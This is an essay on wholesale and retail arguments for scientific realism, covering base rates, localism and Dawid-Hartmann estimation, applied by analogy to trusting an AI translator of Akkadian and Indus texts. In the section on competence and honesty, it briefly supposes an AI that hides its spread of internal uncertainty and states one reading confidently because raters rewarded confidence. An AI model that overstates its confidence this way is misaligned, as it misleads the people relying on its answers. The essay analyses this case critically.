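# Wholesale and Retail Arguments for Realism, and Whether to Trust an AI as a Whole or Claim by Claim

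## The question: one verdict on a source, or many

Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Some philosophers argue for or against it from science's overall record of success or error. Others examine the evidence for one theory or one kind of thing at a time, such as atoms. Anyone deciding how far to believe an artificial intelligence (AI) system faces a similar choice. They can judge the system once and apply that judgement to everything it produces, or they can judge it separately in each area, such as medicine, law, arithmetic and forecasting.

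Suppose an AI system translates ancient texts. Specialists in Akkadian, the language of Babylon, have tested it on four hundred passages they can read themselves, and its translations matched theirs on nearly all of them. A museum then gives the system a photograph of a stone seal from the Indus civilization, and it returns an English sentence. Scholars have no agreed reading of the Indus script, so nobody can say whether the sentence is right. How much should the system's record with Akkadian count in favour of its Indus translation?

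The system is imaginary, but the situation is plausible. In National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Candida Moss asks whether AI can crack the script and describes a dispute among researchers over a claim in a preprint that the Indus language has been decoded. Scholars have been trying to decipher the script for more than a century.

### Two arguments about all of science

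The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines the observable as what people can perceive with their unaided senses in favourable conditions, which includes planets but not protons. Realists believe a theory's claims about both observable and unobservable things. Many antirealists rely on a theory's predictions about what people can observe but withhold belief from the rest. Most realists limit their realism to well-tested theories in mature sciences, and admit that some of those could turn out badly wrong. They call these theories "approximately" true because even the best are probably false in some respect.

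The best-known argument for realism is the no-miracles argument, which starts from the success of science. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Physicists can use it to predict the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion. If the theory got nothing right about the world, the argument goes, such close agreement between prediction and measurement would be a miracle. Hilary Putnam gave the argument its name in 1975, when he wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

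Its main rival, the pessimistic induction, is an argument from history. Many successful theories later proved false, so present theories, however successful, will probably prove false as well. The caloric theory of heat is a standard example. Around 1800 many physicists and chemists held that heat is a weightless, self-repelling fluid, called caloric, that flows from hotter bodies to colder ones. Laplace successfully used the theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound in air, which was too low. But no such fluid exists, and physicists were giving up the theory by the middle of the nineteenth century.

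Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed caloric with the phlogiston theory of combustion, the ether that was supposed to carry light, and about ten others. He guessed ("I daresay") that for every successful past theory whose central terms name something real, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose central terms name nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* questions where this ratio comes from and how anyone could count theories. Some of Laudan's examples are also weak, since few people would rank the four humours of ancient medicine with modern physiology. Caloric is a stronger example, and Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers both kept it when they later drew up lists of false theories with more impressive successes.

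Realists have mostly answered by dividing the theory up. Stathis Psillos argued that the parts of caloric theory that produced its successes survive in later physics, and that the fluid itself contributed nothing to them. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argued from the historical record that beliefs about the fluid's properties were central to what the theory got right. Their dispute is about which claims within one theory its successes supported, and no longer about whether successful theories are true in general.

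### Wholesale and retail

Magnus and Callender introduced the terms "wholesale" and "retail" for this difference. A wholesale argument concerns all or most of the things that our best theories posit. The no-miracles argument for realism and the pessimistic induction against it are both wholesale. A retail argument concerns one specific kind of thing, such as neutrinos.

Their main example is the atom. Someone arguing retail that atoms exist will point to the evidence that persuaded physicists: Einstein and Smoluchowski's theory of Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid) and Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments. Someone arguing wholesale may mention the same work, but only as an instance of a more general pattern. They will argue that atomic theory belongs to a mature science, that the things mature sciences posit generally exist, and that atoms therefore probably exist. This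 argument would work equally well for neutrinos or genes, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to atoms.

Laudan's argument counts caloric as one case among many, but the physicists of the 1840s and 1850s settled the question of caloric with experiments and theory about heat. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, began as a defender of caloric and changed his mind on that evidence.

Magnus and Callender think that both realists and antirealists should put their hopes in retail arguments, chiefly because a wholesale argument depends on a base rate (the share of true theories among all the candidates) that nobody can find out. On a related view, localism, philosophers should debate realism one science, or one part of a science, at a time. Magnus and Callender concede that the distinction between wholesale and retail is a matter of degree. An argument about all of particle physics is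 more retail than one about all of science and less retail than one about the neutrino.

They were not writing about AI, so applying their distinction here is an inference by analogy, and the analogy fits better in some places than in others. The counterpart of a wholesale conclusion is a global verdict, such as that the system is reliable and what it produces should therefore be believed, including the sentence about the seal. A global verdict can also be negative, as when someone catches a chatbot inventing a court case and then believes nothing from any chatbot. The counterpart of a retail conclusion is claim-by-claim trust, where the user believes the system on the kinds of claims it has proved reliable on and suspends judgement on the rest. Under this approach, the museum would check the system's record with undeciphered scripts and find that it has none.

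The second half of this mapping is inexact, because "It has proved reliable on claims of this sort" is still an argument from a track record, whereas Perrin argued from evidence about atoms. Most of what passes for retail trust in an AI system is therefore closer to wholesale argument on a small scale, with "claims of this sort" in place of "mature science". Magnus and Callender can allow such arguments, since they object to statistical arguments only where nobody can establish the base rate independently. For translations from Akkadian, specialists can establish it by counting the correct ones.

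### Four units of assessment

Between "everything the system produces" and "this sentence about this seal" lie many possible groupings. Call the group of claims over which someone judges reliability the unit of assessment. Four sizes are enough for most purposes:

- The whole system. The museum believes the sentence because the system has done well at whatever people have tried it on, tax questions and chemistry included.
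- The domain, meaning what a claim is about. The museum ignores the chemistry and believes the sentence because the system has done well on ancient languages.
- The type of claim, meaning what sort of claim it is: a recalled fact, a calculation, a forecast, a description by the system of its own workings. Translating Akkadian means applying a grammar and a vocabulary that scholars have already worked out. Reading the seal means conjecturing what unknown signs stand for. A museum that attends to this will see two types of claim inside one domain.
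- The single claim. The museum sets the track record aside and looks for evidence about this reading, for example whether the same values for the signs also give sensible text on other seals that played no part in producing it.

Claims in the same domain can be of different types. In medicine, the usual dose of a drug is a recalled fact, while a patient's chance of surviving five years is a forecast. A system could be good at recalled facts in both medicine and law and poor at forecasts in both, or the reverse, and a single score for medicine would hide this.

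The choice of unit can decide the answer before anyone looks at new evidence. If the unit is ancient languages, the four hundred Akkadian passages are a long record, but none of them count when the unit is decipherment. Smaller units make the comparison fairer but leave fewer past cases to compare with, and when the unit is a single claim there are none.

### Claims that nobody can check

A claim is checkable for a given user if that user can find out whether it is true without relying on the source that made it. Checkability depends on who is asking and when. A pharmacist can check a dose in a minute, while the patient may have no way to. Next month's inflation figure is uncheckable today but will be easy to look up once it is published. The reading of the seal is uncheckable for everyone, at least until someone finds new evidence about the script.

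The division resembles the one between observable and unobservable things, and the two debates are most alike here. People test a theory on what they can observe and then have to decide whether to believe its claims about what they can't, much as users test an AI system on claims they can check and then have to decide whether to believe the others. But physicists use the unobservable parts of a theory to derive the predictions they test, so a successful prediction bears on those parts. The sentence about the seal played no part in producing the Akkadian translations, and their accuracy would be no more surprising if the sentence were false. Their accuracy can therefore support the sentence only through something about the process that produced both.

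In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) offer a no-miracles argument about that process. They argue that a system's success at prediction supports the existence of "quasi-representations" inside it, which are structures that would count as representations of the subject if they were also *about* it, in the way a thought is about something. They apply the idea to GraphCast, an AI weather forecasting system, and claim only that the argument is as strong as no-miracles reasoning is elsewhere. Even if they are right, a good record in Akkadian would support the conclusion that the translation system has captured something about Akkadian, but it would not show how much of that is useful for Indus signs.

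Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, doubt that success of this kind requires a miracle or a realist explanation. They argue that training selects a system for getting certain patterns right, and that this selection already explains most of its later successes, which come on inputs that share those patterns. To illustrate, they trained a small image classifier on slides from one Dutch hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. On new slides from the same hospital, it scored 0.98 on AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital. These were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to build the model, because the second hospital prepared and stained its slides differently.

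The classifier's record carried over to the second hospital, with some loss. Pizzochero and Ratti then examined where the errors fell. For each image from the second hospital, they computed the average distance to the most similar training images, as the network internally represents them, on a scale from 0 (identical to a training image) to 1 (nothing in common with any). When they used the ten nearest training images, the median distance was 0.11 for images the classifier labeled correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Its confidence also fell with distance, even among its correct answers.

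Their further conclusion, that most successful outputs lie close to the training data, depends on a scale whose far end no real image reaches, and they say the scale works only for comparisons. The comparison between right and wrong answers is more reliable. It suggests that a record gradually becomes weaker evidence as new cases become less like the old ones, which fits neither a single verdict on the whole system nor a neat division by subject. But this was one small network with one task, and pathologists had labelled every image, so the experimenters could count the errors. A museum with a system that handles many tasks might at best estimate how far an Indus seal lies from anything in the training data, but it could not then count the system's mistakes.

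### Competence and honesty

A verdict on a source may be about its competence, meaning whether it is able to get the claim right, or its honesty, meaning whether its output matches the information it has. With a human witness, these are the questions of whether the witness knows and whether the witness says what they know. Calling an AI system competent or honest does not have to imply that it has a mind or intends anything.

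The debate over realism helps little here because it is almost entirely about competence. A theory has no internal state that could differ from its published equations, but an AI system may have one that differs from its output. Suppose the translation system's internal processing spreads its weight over five quite different readings of the seal, but the system states one of them confidently because the people who rated its answers during training preferred confident ones. That is a failure of honesty in the sense used here. If the processing had settled firmly on one wrong reading, the museum would see the same sentence, but the failure would be one of competence.

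Checking an answer doesn't separate the two faults either, since a specialist can find that a translation is wrong without learning which fault caused it. Still, where people can check answers, they can catch both kinds of fault and train against them. Nobody could have marked a reading of the seal right or wrong during training, so any reward for an answer must have depended on something else, such as how plausible it looked. If honesty is a general trait of the system, it might still carry over from Akkadian to Indus even where competence does not, and the system would then report that it cannot read the seal.

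## The case against arguing about all of science at once

Magnus and Callender object to wholesale arguments on statistical grounds, beginning with a common mistake about medical tests. They took the idea from Colin Howson, who argued in 2000 that the no-miracles argument rests on this mistake, and Peter Lewis, who argued in 2001 that the pessimistic induction does. Neither had applied the criticism to both arguments.

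### False positives

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test detects every case, but it also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. A doctor who tests 1,000 people should expect one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1 in 51 chance, or 2%, of having the disease. Anyone who puts the chance at 95% has ignored the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Devitt recounts in *The "No-Miracles Argument" Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Fallacy* that most of the Harvard Medical School staff and students who were once given a version of this problem made that mistake.

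In the no-miracles argument, success corresponds to the positive test and approximate truth to the disease. Realists hold that a true theory would very probably succeed and that a false one very probably wouldn't. Both claims are about the accuracy of the test. Suppose they are correct, and success is as good a test for truth as the medical test is for the disease. If only one candidate theory in 1,000 is true, a successful theory still has only a 2% chance of being true.

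Magnus and Callender also write the argument out with probabilities. They give a theory a 0.9 chance of success overall, a 0.95 chance if it is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false, and the probability that a successful theory is true comes out at 0.997. The 0.9 is suspect because, given the other two figures, it requires about 94% of theories to be true. A realist who starts from 0.9 has therefore assumed that nearly all the theories are true.

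Whether 0.9 is reasonable depends on which theories are in the pool. If the pool contains every theory that scientists considered on the way to the present ones, Magnus and Callender think nobody can count them or even draw a fair sample. If it contains only the theories that mature sciences now accept, sampling is easy, but almost all of them will be successful because scientists accepted them largely for their success. Any false theories in this pool will be successful too, so success can't help distinguish them from the true ones.

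### A dilemma for realists

A medical test can be useful even when the base rate is low. Doctors can quarantine the 51 people who test positive, or give them a more accurate and more expensive test, and in time the infected ones will fall ill. Magnus and Callender argue that realists have nothing comparable, because nothing like the onset of illness later shows which theories are true. Realists do propose stricter tests, such as whether a theory predicted something new or unified separate fields, but they would still need a base rate to turn the result into a probability that the theory is true.

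This leads to a dilemma. If there is some way of knowing roughly what share of current theories are true, realists have independent grounds for believing the theories, and the no-miracles argument is superfluous. If there isn't, they have to assume that a good share of the theories are true. Antirealists deny this, so the argument begs the question.

The first half of the dilemma is too hasty. Doctors who know that one person in 1,000 has the disease still learn something from a test. Likewise, someone who knew that one theory in ten was true would not yet have grounds for believing any particular theory, and learning that a theory was successful would raise its probability from 10% to about 69%, using the figures for the medical test. Magnus and Callender could answer that finding the share of true theories requires sorting the true from the false, and anyone who could do that would not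 need to rely on success. This is a good answer unless someone can estimate the share without sorting the theories one by one, as the most serious attempt to rescue the no-miracles argument tries to do.

### The same problem for the pessimistic induction

Suppose Laudan's ratio is right, and six successful past theories were false for every one that was true. Success could still be a good sign of truth. Imagine 121 past theories, one true and 120 false, and suppose success is as good a test as the medical one. The true theory succeeds, and so do six (5%) of the false ones. Six of the seven successful theories are then false, which matches Laudan's ratio, even though 95% of the false theories failed.

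His ratio may therefore be due to success being a bad sign of truth, or to true theories having been rare. A realist can accept that they were rare and add that they are more common now because scientific methods have improved. To rule this out, antirealists would have to show that the share of true theories hasn't changed, and they have no better way of knowing that share than realists do. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. However many balls someone draws, they can infer the original urn's mix only if the two urns have the same mix.

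Lewis thought that a fair test would need a survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful. Nobody has attempted one, and Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to count theories. Newtonian mechanics, for example, changed over time, and different physicists held different versions of it, so it could be counted as one theory or several.

They think this explains why the two sides talk past each other. Antirealists look for more successful theories that were false, while realists tighten the definition of success so that fewer false theories meet it, and neither side supplies the base rate. They concede that hundreds of clear counterexamples would be awkward for realists, who could then keep the link between success and truth only by supposing that true theories are extremely rare. But philosophers have only a handful of cases and still disagree about them.

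Some wholesale arguments are not statistical, so they have no base rate to neglect. According to the argument from underdetermination, every theory has rivals that make the same observable predictions, so the evidence can never favour what the theory implies about unobservable things. Magnus and Callender reply that an argument strong enough to cover every theory would also undermine predictions about observable things. If the argument is any weaker, whether it succeeds depends on the details of each case. Some rival theories in quantum physics, for instance, agree about much of what exists. This reply is brief, as they admit, and a determined antirealist could press further.

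### Atoms and the W particle

Some retail arguments avoid the base-rate problem because they use no statistics about theories. Arguments and experiments like Perrin's changed the mind of Max Planck, whom Magnus and Callender call the most forceful opponent of atomism, and nobody had to argue that most atomic theories turn out to be true. Similarly, a doctor who can see the microbe that causes a disease under a microscope has evidence that doesn't depend in any obvious way on how common the disease is.

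Other retail arguments are statistical, but scientists can find the base rates they need. The W particle is one of the carriers of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam's theory required it, and physicists recorded collisions with the right mass and momentum and none of the jets of particles that would have pointed to something else. But some other process might have produced the same results. If that happened often, the collisions would have been weak evidence, like a positive test for a rare disease. Physicists could work out how often it happened because they had separately tested their theories of the other particles and collisions involved.

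A critic might ask whether the tests of those other theories also relied on base rates, and so on without end. Magnus and Callender see no particular reason to think so. If the regress is endless, they say, it is a general problem of scepticism, which they were not trying to solve. That seems fair, but the example also shows how much a retail argument can depend on other retail arguments. The case for the W particle is only as good as the physics behind the background estimates, so anyone who accepts the case has already accepted many of those other arguments.

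### Objections to arguing retail

An anonymous referee asked Magnus and Callender why a retail argument couldn't be turned into a wholesale one. Certain features of the evidence made it reasonable to believe in atoms by the early twentieth century. The referee asked why people shouldn't believe in the things a theory posits whenever the evidence for it has those same features.

Magnus and Callender answer by appealing to the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle about whether philosophers should begin with a general test for justified belief and see which beliefs pass it, or begin with clearly justified beliefs and look for what they have in common. They begin with the particular beliefs. They allow that all good retail arguments may have something in common, but the history of science is so varied that the common feature might be a long, disjointed list that wouldn't help settle new cases.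 This is a guess about what philosophers would find if they looked, though nobody has yet produced the short, useful list that would refute it.

In *Piecemeal Realism*, Arthur Fine (1991) accused realists who argue case by case of moving their school "to where conditions seem optimal for its defense" and then insinuating that they could make the same case elsewhere if they had the time. Magnus and Callender agree with him about anyone who uses atoms as a stand-in for the rest of science, because that person assumes atoms are a representative case, which is again a statistical claim about all of science. They recommend studying each case for its own sake.

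A retail approach will probably lead to realism about some things and antirealism about others. They suggest there may be good reasons to be a realist about neutrinos and an antirealist about top quarks. In a footnote, they report that André Kukla thought such a mixed science would be irrational, and reply that fitting one's opinions to the particular evidence looks to them like a model of rationality. Kukla's charge would be serious against someone who believed in one thing and not another when the evidence for both was equally good, but a retail approach doesn't require that.

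Deciding which arguments count as retail is harder. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, discusses an argument by Kyle Stanford that can be nearly retail or nearly wholesale, depending on its scope. Stanford argued that past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favourite theories, so present scientists are probably failing too. The argument is towards the retail end if its conclusion covers only theories that scientists reached by eliminating the rivals they had thought of. Stanford sometimes extends it to nearly all fundamental theories, which makes it close to wholesale. Magnus points out that it has one advantage over the pessimistic induction because it generalises about scientists rather than theories. There is a fact about how many scientists were at work between 1800 and 1850, even if the records are poor, but there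 may be no such fact about how many theories they considered. Hricko (2014), in *Retail Realism and Wholesale Treatments of Theoretical Entities*, argues that even a verdict on one kind of thing can be too broad if it treats that thing as the same in every theory where it appears.

### Which theories is the argument about?

Several realists and former realist allies have replied that the medical example misrepresents the no-miracles argument. Devitt once accepted the example, and presented it in talks at eight places in 2014 and 2015 without hearing an objection. He now thinks it concerns the wrong theories. Realists claim only that well-established successful theories are probably true. These are theories that scientists have tested thoroughly and agree on, which excludes speculation at the frontier and theories that scientists use only as tools for prediction. If so, the argument doesn't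 depend on how common truth is among theories in general.

Devitt compares well-established theories to chefs at restaurants with three Michelin stars, all of whom are successful. Suppose someone proposes that most of these chefs trained at one of a few top cooking schools, because this would best explain their success. The proposal is about the share of three-star chefs who went to those schools, so it would be no objection that few chefs in general did. Similarly, realists are drawing a conclusion about what share of well-established theories are true, so Devitt thinks it makes no sense to accuse them of neglecting that share.

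Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, argues that the charge of fallacy assumes someone picked the theory at random. If a doctor tests a patient because the patient already has symptoms, the rate of the disease in the whole population is the wrong place to start.

Both replies clear realists of one mistake, but neither supplies the missing base rate. A doctor may know from experience how often patients with those symptoms have the disease, and anyone curious about the chefs can read their CVs. Nobody has a comparable way to check well-established theories. Devitt himself agrees that realists haven't adequately supported their conclusion, and he still considers the no-miracles argument weak. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* (2022), a conference abstract, defends the argument by claiming that people can generally commit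 the fallacy only when they have access to the base rate. "Fallacy" may therefore be the wrong word, but the conclusion still doesn't follow without the base rate.

Stathis Psillos tried to show that it is sometimes right to ignore a base rate. One of his examples is a puzzle about a taxi that hits someone at night in a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. The chance that it was blue is about 41%, but most people answer 80%. Psillos argued that a base rate should count only when it helps to explain what happened. He concluded that the large number of false theories is irrelevant, because falsity doesn't explain success.

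Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, applies the same reasoning to medicine. Being healthy doesn't explain a positive test either, so a doctor who followed Psillos would ignore how rare the disease was and diagnose it in a patient with less than a 2% chance of having it. That is a good reason to reject Psillos's rule. Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, had already concluded that the failure of Psillos's defence left no realistic hope for the argument.

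A realist could also give up probabilities and argue that truth is the best explanation of success. Dyck thinks this would deprive realists of their best reply to Laudan's list, which is that true theories used to be rare. If realists insist that only truth can explain success, this reply leaves them unable to explain why the false theories on the list succeeded.

### Counting successes in one field

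In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a way to estimate the base rate indirectly. They start from how often theories in a research field succeed when scientists test them, which is easier to observe than how often they are true. Let T mean that a theory is approximately true, S that it succeeds, and R the observed rate of success in its field. Some of the successes come from true theories and the rest from false ones:

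P(S|R) = P(S|T,R) × P(T|R) + P(S|not-T,R) × (1 − P(T|R))

Rearranging this gives the base rate:

P(T|R) = (P(S|R) − P(S|not-T,R)) / (P(S|T,R) − P(S|not-T,R))

For example, suppose that 30% of the theories in a field succeed, and that true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. The share of true theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.25. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a successful theory is true is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3, or 0.75. In a field of 1,000 theories, 225 of the 250 true theories and 75 of the 750 false ones would succeed, so 225 of the 300 successful theories would be true.

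The reasoning is valid, and it avoids the first half of Magnus and Callender's dilemma because we can estimate how many theories are true without identifying any of them. The field doesn't need an impressive record either. Dyck notes that if the field's success rate is more than twice the rate at which false theories succeed, a successful theory must be more likely true than false.

The problem is that nobody has measured that last rate. The table below varies the success rate of false theories and keeps the other figures as before, with 30% of theories succeeding and true theories succeeding 90% of the time.

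| Share of false theories that succeed | Share of all theories that are true | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 88% |
| 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 15% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 14% | 43% |
| 25% | 8% | 23% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

The realist wins comfortably at 10% and loses at 20%, and it is hard to see what would convince an antirealist to accept the lower figure. Laudan's examples are reasons to raise it, as are theories that succeeded by luck. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) examines Paul Drude's theory of electrons in metals as a case of success by coincidence, and compares it with Arnold Sommerfeld's prediction of the fine-structure formula for spectral lines. A few such cases show that the rate isn't zero, but they can't establish what it is.

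Dyck points out that the success rate has to cover all the theories scientists selected for testing, including the failures. Scientists discard obviously bad theories before that stage, so the false ones that remain will probably succeed more often than a false theory picked at random. An antirealist who would accept a 10% success rate for false theories in general has good reason to want a higher rate for the tested ones.

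Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, questions whether a field's past success is much evidence about a new theory. He imagines a group of weather forecasters in ancient Greece who have been right fairly often, and asks whether anyone should expect a newcomer to do as well just because she also forecasts the weather. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends Dawid and Hartmann on this point. Nyström argues that people who know nothing else about the newcomer should treat her as a random member of the group, and that a critic who thinks she is different should explain how. Nyström is right about the probabilities, but scientists nearly always know something else about a new theory, so in practice they would have to argue about how closely it resembles the earlier ones.

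Boge also considers fields where several incompatible theories are successful at once, as in nuclear physics. If the theories in a field fall into five equal groups that contradict one another, at most a fifth of them can be true, whereas the example above required a quarter. Nyström accepts the arithmetic and replies that we should raise our estimate of how often false theories succeed, which means moving to the 15% row of the table or further down. This keeps the method but weakens the realist's conclusion.

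Historians might in principle settle some of these figures by counting, but they would first have to agree which theories were true. Dyck's example is the nineteenth-century wave theory of light. Cornelis Menke uses its repeated successes to support the no-miracles argument in optics, while Laudan counts it as false because it posited an ether. The historical record also has gaps, which are unlikely to be random.

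Nyström argues only that the frequency-based argument is valid, and leaves realists to defend the assumed error rates. So the argument no longer ignores the base rate, but the dispute is now about which field to choose and how often false theories succeed. The argument is also narrower, because a success rate for optics can't support a conclusion about genetics. In a later paper, Boge lists Dawid and Hartmann alongside Magnus and Callender as part of a trend towards localism.

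### Sampling what an AI system produces

Applying this to AI is again an inference by analogy. Where people can check an AI system's claims, they can also take a fair sample of them, which nobody can do with scientific theories. The museum's specialists can list every Akkadian passage the system has translated, pick 400 at random and mark them. They know what counts as one translation, and if the museum keeps complete records, the list will include the failures. If 380 are correct, they can estimate without a no-miracles argument that the base rate for passages of that kind is 95%, give or take about two percentage points.

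The specialists could also draw the system's readings of Indus seals at random, but nobody could check them. The museum is in the same position as the person with two urns. However many Akkadian translations it checks, the result will apply to the seals only if the system is equally accurate on both.

Dawid and Hartmann's method doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the system labels 90% of its correct Akkadian translations and 10% of its wrong ones "confident". It then labels 30% of its Indus readings confident. The formula implies that a quarter of all the Indus readings are correct, and three quarters of the confident ones. But the 90% and 10% rates come from Akkadian and may not hold for Indus. If the system labels 30% of its *wrong* Indus readings confident, every reading could be wrong and the museum would see the same share of confident labels.

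The physicists who found the W particle could independently estimate how often something else would look like one. The museum could try something similar by training a system on data with every trace of the solution to Linear B, a script scholars can already read, removed and then asking the system to decipher it. This would give an error rate for decipherment, but even a low rate might not carry over to the seals, because Linear B turned out to record an early form of Greek, while nobody knows what language, if any, the Indus signs record.

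## How small the unit of assessment should be

Someone who gives up on judging all of science at once has to choose a smaller unit. It could be a science such as chemistry, a branch of it, a single theory or a single claim. Philosophers of science disagree about how small the unit should be and whether the record of one unit can be evidence about another.

### One science at a time

In *Going Local*, Asay distinguishes two forms of localism about whole sciences and their branches, and defends only the methodological form. First-order localism means reaching different verdicts on different sciences. A first-order localist might fully believe the best theories in biology, believe only what the equations describe in quantum physics (structural realism), and believe only what psychology implies about observable things (constructive empiricism). Methodological localism is the rule that each science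 should be examined separately before reaching a verdict on it. People who follow this rule could still end up as realists about every science.

In their usual versions, structural realism and constructive empiricism each limit belief to one part of a theory. Each picks out the same part in every science, so neither is localist in Asay's sense.

Asay thinks his best argument is the diversity of the sciences, which deal with quarks, bacteria, ecosystems and desires. The reasons for doubting that quarks exist have little to do with the reasons for doubting that desires do. Mathematics and ethics are more uniform, so a single debate about realism makes more sense there. He imagines someone who lumps ethics and aesthetics together as "normativity", observes that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, and concludes that moral values aren't real either. He thinks philosophers who argue about "science"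 as a whole risk the same mistake.

Asay also argues from the disunity of science. If biology and psychology reduced to fundamental physics, a realist about physics could probably be a realist about everything. If they don't, a verdict on realism about physics doesn't settle the question for the other sciences. Methods also differ, sometimes within one science. Some researchers reconstruct the past from whatever fossils and rocks have survived, while others set up experiments to test a hypothesis. Carol Cleland has argued that historical research is as trustworthy as experiment, while Derek Turner has argued that it is less trustworthy in some respects. Asay doesn't take sides, and thinks that the answer may vary by field and that philosophers have to look at the evidence in each.

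Asay's last argument is against generalising from too few cases. Augustin Fresnel treated light as a wave in an elastic ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory describes light in terms of an electromagnetic field, but it retains Fresnel's equations for the intensity of light. John Worrall concluded in 1989 that we should believe what successful theories imply about the structure of unobservable things, but not about their nature, a view called structural realism. But it is hard to find any structure shared by the theory that poisonous air causes disease and the later theory that microscopic organisms do. Asay thinks Worrall's example may support structural realism about light, but not about genes or disease.

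These arguments make it risky to extend a verdict from one science to another, but they don't show that a whole science is the right unit. Chemistry has branches, each branch has many theories, and each theory contains many claims. Asay considers the objection that localism will therefore collapse into "hyperlocalism", with a separate debate about every claim. He has no objection in principle to units that small, but he thinks people should draw boundaries where they are useful, and that at some point further division stops being useful. A debate about whether even numbers exist would probably teach us nothing that a debate about numbers wouldn't. His advice is sensible, but it gives no way to tell in advance which boundaries will be useful.

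### One theory at a time

Park (2019), in *Localism vs. Individualism for the Scientific Realism Debate*, argues that Asay's premises support a more extreme position than Asay's own. Park defends individualism, the view that the unit of assessment is always a single theory and that only scientists' arguments for that theory count as evidence for it. Localism allows small pessimistic inductions. For example, a localist can argue that Maxwell's theory of light will be rejected because the particle theory and Fresnel's wave theory were rejected before it. Park wants to exclude all such arguments.

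He applies Asay's arguments within a single science. Caloric differs from the moving molecules of the later kinetic theory of heat at least as much as a field differs from a mitochondrion. If such differences prevent us from generalising across sciences, they should also prevent us from generalising from one theory of heat to the next. Methods also change within a science. Copernican astronomers, for example, trusted telescopes, while Ptolemaic ones did not. A few nineteenth-century theories of light are also a poor basis for predicting the fate of all later ones.

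Park adds what he calls a basic rule: anyone deciding whether to believe a claim should evaluate the argument for that claim, not the argument for another. He thinks philosophers of mind already follow this rule. When they consider property dualism, the view that the mind has non-physical properties, they examine its defenders' arguments and don't count how many earlier theories of the mind failed.

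The basic rule is too strict. Suppose a laboratory publishes two papers on different proteins, and the earlier one turns out to be wrong because of a faulty instrument. If the later paper used the same instrument, we have good reason to doubt it, even though its conclusion is different. Elliott (2023), in *How and Why to Localise the Scientific Realism Debate*, makes a similar point about the history of science. A pessimist can argue that scientists supported an old theory and a new one by the same method, so the old theory's failure is evidence against the method. The methods may have been different, but we can only find out by comparing them.

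Park anticipates a reply like this. He says that if localists treat the arguments for caloric and for molecules as similar, they must also treat the arguments for mitochondria and for the strings of string theory as similar. This doesn't follow, because similarity is a matter of degree. Two theories of heat may be alike in relevant ways that cell biology and string theory are not.

A referee also pointed out to Park that scientists can't test a theory without relying on other assumptions. Park replied that one theory's failure still doesn't count against another. But it can if both theories rely on the assumption that proved false, just as both papers relied on the faulty instrument.

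Park has a better case when he complains that localists don't explain when a pessimistic induction is legitimate. Asay apparently allows the failures of earlier theories to count against a whole science, but it is unclear whether the same failures still count when the unit of assessment is a single claim. Elliott agrees that this is a gap.

### Evidence that belongs to one domain

In *Doing Away with the No Miracles Argument*, Fitzpatrick reaches a position close to Park's but gives a better reason for discounting old failures. Unlike Magnus and Callender, he doesn't think the no-miracles argument neglects base rates, but he still thinks realists should drop it because it makes their position harder to defend. Anyone who claims that success in general is a sign of truth has to explain away every successful theory that proved false. Someone who defends atoms with Perrin's evidence doesn't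 have to, because the supporters of phlogiston and the ether had quite different evidence.

Fitzpatrick calls this the local strategy. It starts from the evidence that persuaded scientists of a particular claim, but he admits that evidence alone won't persuade everyone. Pierre Duhem, for example, never accepted atoms, because he rejected any explanation that appealed to unobservable things. Realists need a general philosophical argument against that position, though Fitzpatrick thinks the no-miracles argument doesn't work against it either.

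A pessimist can reply that even if the evidence is new, scientists still reason from it in the same way. Supporters of the ether and supporters of atoms both inferred that the best explanation of their results was true. Sherrilyn Roush answers that scientific methods have changed drastically, partly because scientists learned from their failures. Fitzpatrick sees a drawback here, since methods that have changed so much may well change again. He prefers to say that "inference to the best explanation" is too loose a description to have a meaningful track record, because whether such an inference is any good depends on what scientists already know about the problem.

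This fits the material theory of induction, which John Norton has developed over the past two decades. He holds that facts about a domain, rather than universal rules, determine which inductive inferences are good there. In one of his examples, a chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a pure element generally melt at the same temperature. The same reasoning about wax would fail because there are many kinds of wax. The two inferences have the same form, so it takes some chemistry to know which to trust.

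In the museum's case, a shared grammar and vocabulary justify generalizing from 400 Akkadian passages to the next one, but nobody knows of a comparable fact connecting Akkadian with the Indus signs.

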